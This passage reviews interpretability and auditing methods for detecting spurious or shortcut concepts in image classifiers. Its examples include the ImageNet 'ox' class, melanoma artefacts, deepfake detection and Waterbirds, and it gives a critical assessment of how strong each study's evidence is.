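The alignments describe only a neuron's top images, so SemanticLens also estimates how much each neuron matters. It starts from the class score for one image and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons according to their contributions. A neuron's relevance to a class is its highest share in any test image, so a single unusual image can make a neuron look important.

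The names are much better than chance but often not the best available. To test them, the researchers generated images for each possible name and measured which ones activated the neuron most. A perfect name would score 1. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the average was 0.75 when the possible names were ImageNet classes and 0.45 when they were Broden's objects, parts, colours and textures. Random names scored below 0.1 in both cases. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did about as well overall, and the ranking of the methods depended on the network and the list of names.

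### The ox audit and 26 other classes

Dreyer and colleagues first tried the full procedure on the ImageNet class "ox", using the same ResNet-50. Their valid list had 16 concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and their spurious list had 19, such as savanna and cart. The network had relevant neurons for horns and for short, rough fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people.

Some of these would have been easy to miss. When the researchers labelled the network's neurons with an earlier list of phrases, several relevant neurons matched nothing on it. Their top images showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur with oxen in the training data. The neuron for Indian people was also relevant to the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

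To test how these concepts affect the output, the researchers generated pictures containing the spurious concepts but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When the pictures contained only one of the concepts, such as palm trees, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen ox photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen generated picture more than 98% of the time. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

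The combined result is good evidence that context can push the network towards "ox". The high AUCs for single concepts are weaker evidence that each one is harmless. If palm trees raised the "ox" score from −2 to 3 but every real ox scored at least 8, the AUC would still be a perfect 1. Comparing otherwise identical pictures with and without palm trees would have measured their effect directly. Someone also has to check the pictures for unintended animals, since an image generator may well add an ox to a cart.

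A comparison with another network, VGG-16, is more persuasive. According to the neuron analysis, both networks used concepts related to carts and savannas, but only the ResNet used palm trees. When the researchers replaced the savanna in the generated pictures with palm trees, the ResNet responded much more strongly than VGG-16, so the neuron analysis had correctly predicted a difference in behaviour.

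They then compared the ResNet's neurons with expected concepts for 26 more classes. In every class, some of the relevant neurons responded to spurious or background concepts. Snow was relevant to "shovel", children to "screwdriver" and African American people to "steel drum".

This finding depends on what the researchers counted as valid. The expected concepts for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", while those for "shovel" describe the tool and leave out snow. A snow neuron could count as valid for foxes and as background for shovels. A neuron can also be relevant without changing many answers. The audit is good evidence that this network commonly uses context, but "26 out of 26" is weak evidence of how often context leads to a mistake.

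### From finding artefacts to repairing the model

In the melanoma audit, Dreyer and colleagues used a CLIP-type model trained on skin lesions and described each neuron by its top 20 images from a test set of 2,533. Neurons for reddened skin and blue plasters were highly relevant to the "not melanoma" answer. Neurons for scale bars were slightly more relevant to "melanoma".

Retraining reduced the model's sensitivity to artefacts far more than deleting 40 of the 512 neurons did. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with a reported rise from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanomas.

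The researchers also used the audit when retraining the model. They looked at the top images of the artefact neurons to find training images with artefacts, removed those images, and then pasted in artefacts at random so that a plaster no longer predicted the diagnosis. For this model, using the neurons to examine the training data was more useful than deleting the neurons.

### Ink marks, scalps and wires

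Janizek and colleagues used VCR to investigate why solved examples affected predictions for lighter and darker skin differently. They ran it four times on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, for lighter and darker skin, each with and without solved examples in the prompt. In every run except the one for lighter skin with solved examples, the top concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "Tattoo", "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) or both.

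Both concepts were misnamed. The images that best matched them showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. An auditor who read only the names might have accepted small bleeds as a medical sign.

The researchers predicted from this pattern that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" in the same three settings but not in the fourth. To test this, they generated pictures of plain skin and added four purple dots to each. The results matched the prediction in all four settings. This is stronger evidence than a single successful edit, because a general reaction to odd-looking pictures would probably have appeared in the fourth setting too.

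However, the pictures contained no lesions. The prompt was about a lesion, and only the dots on the skin could be one, so the model may have treated them as dark moles instead of ink. Adding the dots beside real lesions, and using brown dots as a control, would help separate the two explanations.

Using VCR, the researchers also found that OpenFlamingo-4B gave lower probabilities of malignancy for images of faces, necks and scalps. Words such as "neck", "collar" and "teeth" lowered the probability, as did "hair", whose top images mainly showed scalps. They then confirmed the effect with generated images.

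The experiment shows that the background shifts the model's score. The researchers conclude that the model gives lower probabilities to identical lesions on the face or scalp, but the experiment doesn't quite show this because the pictures had no lesions. The shift might be smaller when there is an obvious tumour to classify. Placing the same lesion on both backgrounds would settle the question, which matters because an underestimate on the scalp could delay a diagnosis. The test also used only lighter skin.

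"Wiring" was one of the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Its top images showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill, so a model that relies on them would be least useful for patients whom no one has examined yet. The obvious next test would be to erase the wires from the X-rays.

### Frequency and sensitivity in a deepfake detector

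A July 2026 audit gives both measures for every concept it found. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, examined a network that classifies face images as real or manipulated. They used a method that finds directions in a layer without labels, set the number of concepts to 16, and measured sensitivity with RCAV. Five of the concepts show how differently the two measures can behave:

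| Concept | Real images | NeuralTextures fakes | Face2Face fakes | Sensitivity of the "real" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.13 |
| Skin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 |
| Nose and mouth | 89.5% | 76.4% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| Skin flaw | 3.4% | 4.0% | 75.6% | −0.35 |
| Unnamed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

NeuralTextures and Face2Face are two ways of manipulating a face. The background concept is present in every image and has almost no effect. The skin concept is also present in every image, so its over-representation is zero for any set of top images, yet the "real" score is quite sensitive to it. The unnamed concept has one of the highest sensitivity scores, so an auditor who ranked by sensitivity alone would have put it near the top. A step in its direction changes the output, but the concept can't explain any of the detector's answers on these images because none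 of them contain it.

The table also suggests that the detector might be weak on NeuralTextures fakes. Like real images, most of these fakes contain the nose-and-mouth concept that counts as evidence of a real face, and few contain the skin flaw. An auditor should check the detector's accuracy on them separately.

The researchers named the concepts partly from their sensitivity scores, with names such as "real-nose" and "fake-nose". These names are less informative than they seem, because they identify the part of the face and whether it is classed as real or fake, but not what about the nose makes it look that way.

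Vanian and colleagues could also correct 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by changing the activations along the most influential directions. This confirms that the directions strongly affect the output, but it is weak evidence that they represent the named concepts, because the researchers chose directions with high sensitivity and shifted the activations until the output changed. The researchers note that the concepts probably won't apply to another detector or dataset, so each new model may need its own analysis.

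### Searching a transformer's weights for shortcuts

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts automatically by comparing how strongly each concept feeds into a class with how often it appears with that class. They use a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rewrites the input to each layer's small network as a few active features and learns to reproduce each network's output from the features of the same and earlier layers.

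Once trained, its weights show how features connect. If feature *s* adds the vector *d*ₛ,ₗ to layer *l*, and *eₜ* is the vector of weights that activates a later feature *t*, the strength of the connection is

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_{l} d_{s,l}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers between them. These weights are the same for every image. To look for shortcuts, the method finds the late feature with the most influence on a class, then lists the earlier features that have strong connections to it but are rarely active in the same images of that class. For "freight car" it flagged graffiti, and for "hummingbird" a bird feeder. Both agree with earlier work on the same kind of classifier.

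Two plausible examples are encouraging, but the rule would miss the most serious shortcuts. If 90% of melanoma photographs include a ruler, the features for rulers and melanoma will often be active together. If the connection between them is also strong, the rule would put the ruler in the group Chen and colleagues call causal, along with the valid signs. They combine images from three datasets to make this less likely, but that works only if the added datasets don't have the same bias. The rule can also flag valid signs that are rare.

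Chen and colleagues also warn that features can be strongly connected in the weights merely because they share the same space, even if they are seldom active together. In a test on CLIP, they replaced the activations of ten features per class with average values. Accuracy fell from 60% to 48% when they chose the features by weight alone, and to 22% when they also considered how often the features were active together. The weights are therefore least trustworthy for pairs that are rarely active together, and the search for shortcuts depends on such pairs.

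They also used the features to repair a classifier on Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training images have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so a classifier can use the background instead of the bird. Replacing the features that mattered for only one type of background raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing random features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. However, the researchers had to sort the training images by background first, which an auditor can do only after identifying the shortcut. Results for landbirds over water would also have been useful, because a classifier that answered "waterbird" more often would do better on waterbirds over land.

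### Finding shortcuts from the model's mistakes

A model's errors can reveal a shortcut that no one has labelled. If a classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, it will tend to miss those on land and to misclassify landbirds on water. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, turned this into a method that needs only the ordinary class labels:

1. For each class, the method cuts patches from the images that the model assigned to it. It then breaks their activations down into a small number of concept vectors, ten in the case of Waterbirds.
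2. It takes each misclassified image and changes the activations by one step along the gradient, in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely.
3. It records which concepts this step switches on in images of the class that the model missed, and which it switches off in images that the model wrongly assigned to the class.

The bias score is the average of the two net shares. Suppose the model missed 40 waterbirds, and the step switches the concept "sea" on in 30 of them and off in 2, a net share of 0.70. The model also misclassified 50 landbirds as waterbirds, and the step switches "sea" off in 35 of them and on in 5, a net share of 0.60. The score is 0.65, above the cut-off of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues chose.

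The method combines frequency and sensitivity more closely than its description suggests. With two classes and a layer that feeds directly into a linear classifier, every step moves the activations along the same line, towards one class or the other. Whether a concept switches on then depends on whether it lies along that line and was missing from the image. A high score therefore means that the output is sensitive to the concept and that the concept is rare among missed images and common among false alarms.

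To check the flagged concepts, the researchers removed them from the activations without retraining the model. They also tried removing the same number of random concepts. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut is gender. The worst group is the combination of class and shortcut with the lowest accuracy:

| Accuracy | Original model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
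|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, overall | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA, worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The gain of 17.9 points on Waterbirds is good evidence that the method found something the model relied on, since removing random concepts did not help the worst group. But the researchers set the cut-off and other options partly by studying Waterbirds, where they knew the answer. CelebA is the fairer test because they kept the same settings. The gain there was 10.4 points, but the results for random concepts varied too much for a conclusive comparison.

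On CelebA, the flagged concepts also correlated only weakly with gender. They seemed to represent the length and shape of the hair, which partly indicate gender in these portraits. The method works with small patches, so it can't easily represent a property spread over a whole face. An auditor relying on it would have reported hair length, which may be closer than gender to what the model uses.

The method's main weakness is that it needs the model to make mistakes. If every waterbird in the audit set is on water and every landbird is on land, a model that uses only the background makes no errors, so there is nothing to analyse. Vitry and colleagues suggest using stress tests or images from a different source when errors are few. The method can also raise false alarms. A half-hidden waterbird may lack the visible features of a waterbird, and the step would then switch on those valid features.

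### Auditing the data instead of the model

Some audits examine the training data directly, so they don't depend on finding a model's mistakes. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and used the autoencoder's features to describe the images in each class of a dataset. It found that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

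ConceptScope uses masking to separate concepts that are part of an object from those in its surroundings. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.28 to "sea turtle". The similarity is 0.20 with the shell masked and 0.25 with only the shell visible. ConceptScope averages the ratios 0.28/0.20 and 0.25/0.28, which gives the shell a score of 1.15. If the similarity is 0.27 with the beach masked and 0.15 with only the beach visible, the beach scores 0.79. ConceptScope treats concepts with unusually high scores for a class as part of the object and the rest as context. It labels a context concept a bias if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

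By this rule, the datasets averaged 2.45 biases per class. The number depends heavily on the cut-off, because some context concept will nearly always be more common than the others. Individual findings are more useful. For example, "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian cultural settings in ImageNet, and "ice skating rink" with New York City in SUN397, a scene dataset.

Choi and Lim also tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases. For each bias, ConceptScope retrieved the ten images that seemed to show that bias most strongly. On Waterbirds, all ten were correct for ConceptScope and for the two best rival methods. On NICO++, a harder collection, 73–74% were correct, compared with 60–67% for the best rival. The rivals train a classifier and study its failures, so they can miss a bias that has no counterexamples in the test images.

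Auditing the training data can reveal shortcuts that a model could learn, but finding out which ones it did learn requires auditing the model itself. A beach appears in 75% of the turtle photographs, so a model could learn to use sand as evidence of a turtle, but one that recognises shells well may not rely on sand. Two models trained on the same photographs can also differ, as the ResNet and VGG-16 did with palm trees. A model may also have learned a shortcut from earlier training on data that the auditor never had access to.

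Choi and Lim partly extended auditing from data to models by dividing test images into four groups, by whether the object and its usual context were strongly or weakly present, and running 34 ImageNet models on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the context was weak, lower still when only the object was weak, and lowest when both were weak.

The drop when only the context is weak is consistent with models relying on context, but a turtle may also be harder to recognise underwater than on a beach. Moving the same turtle from sand to water would test this. An auditor can use the data audit to choose which of a thousand classes to test first and which background to change.
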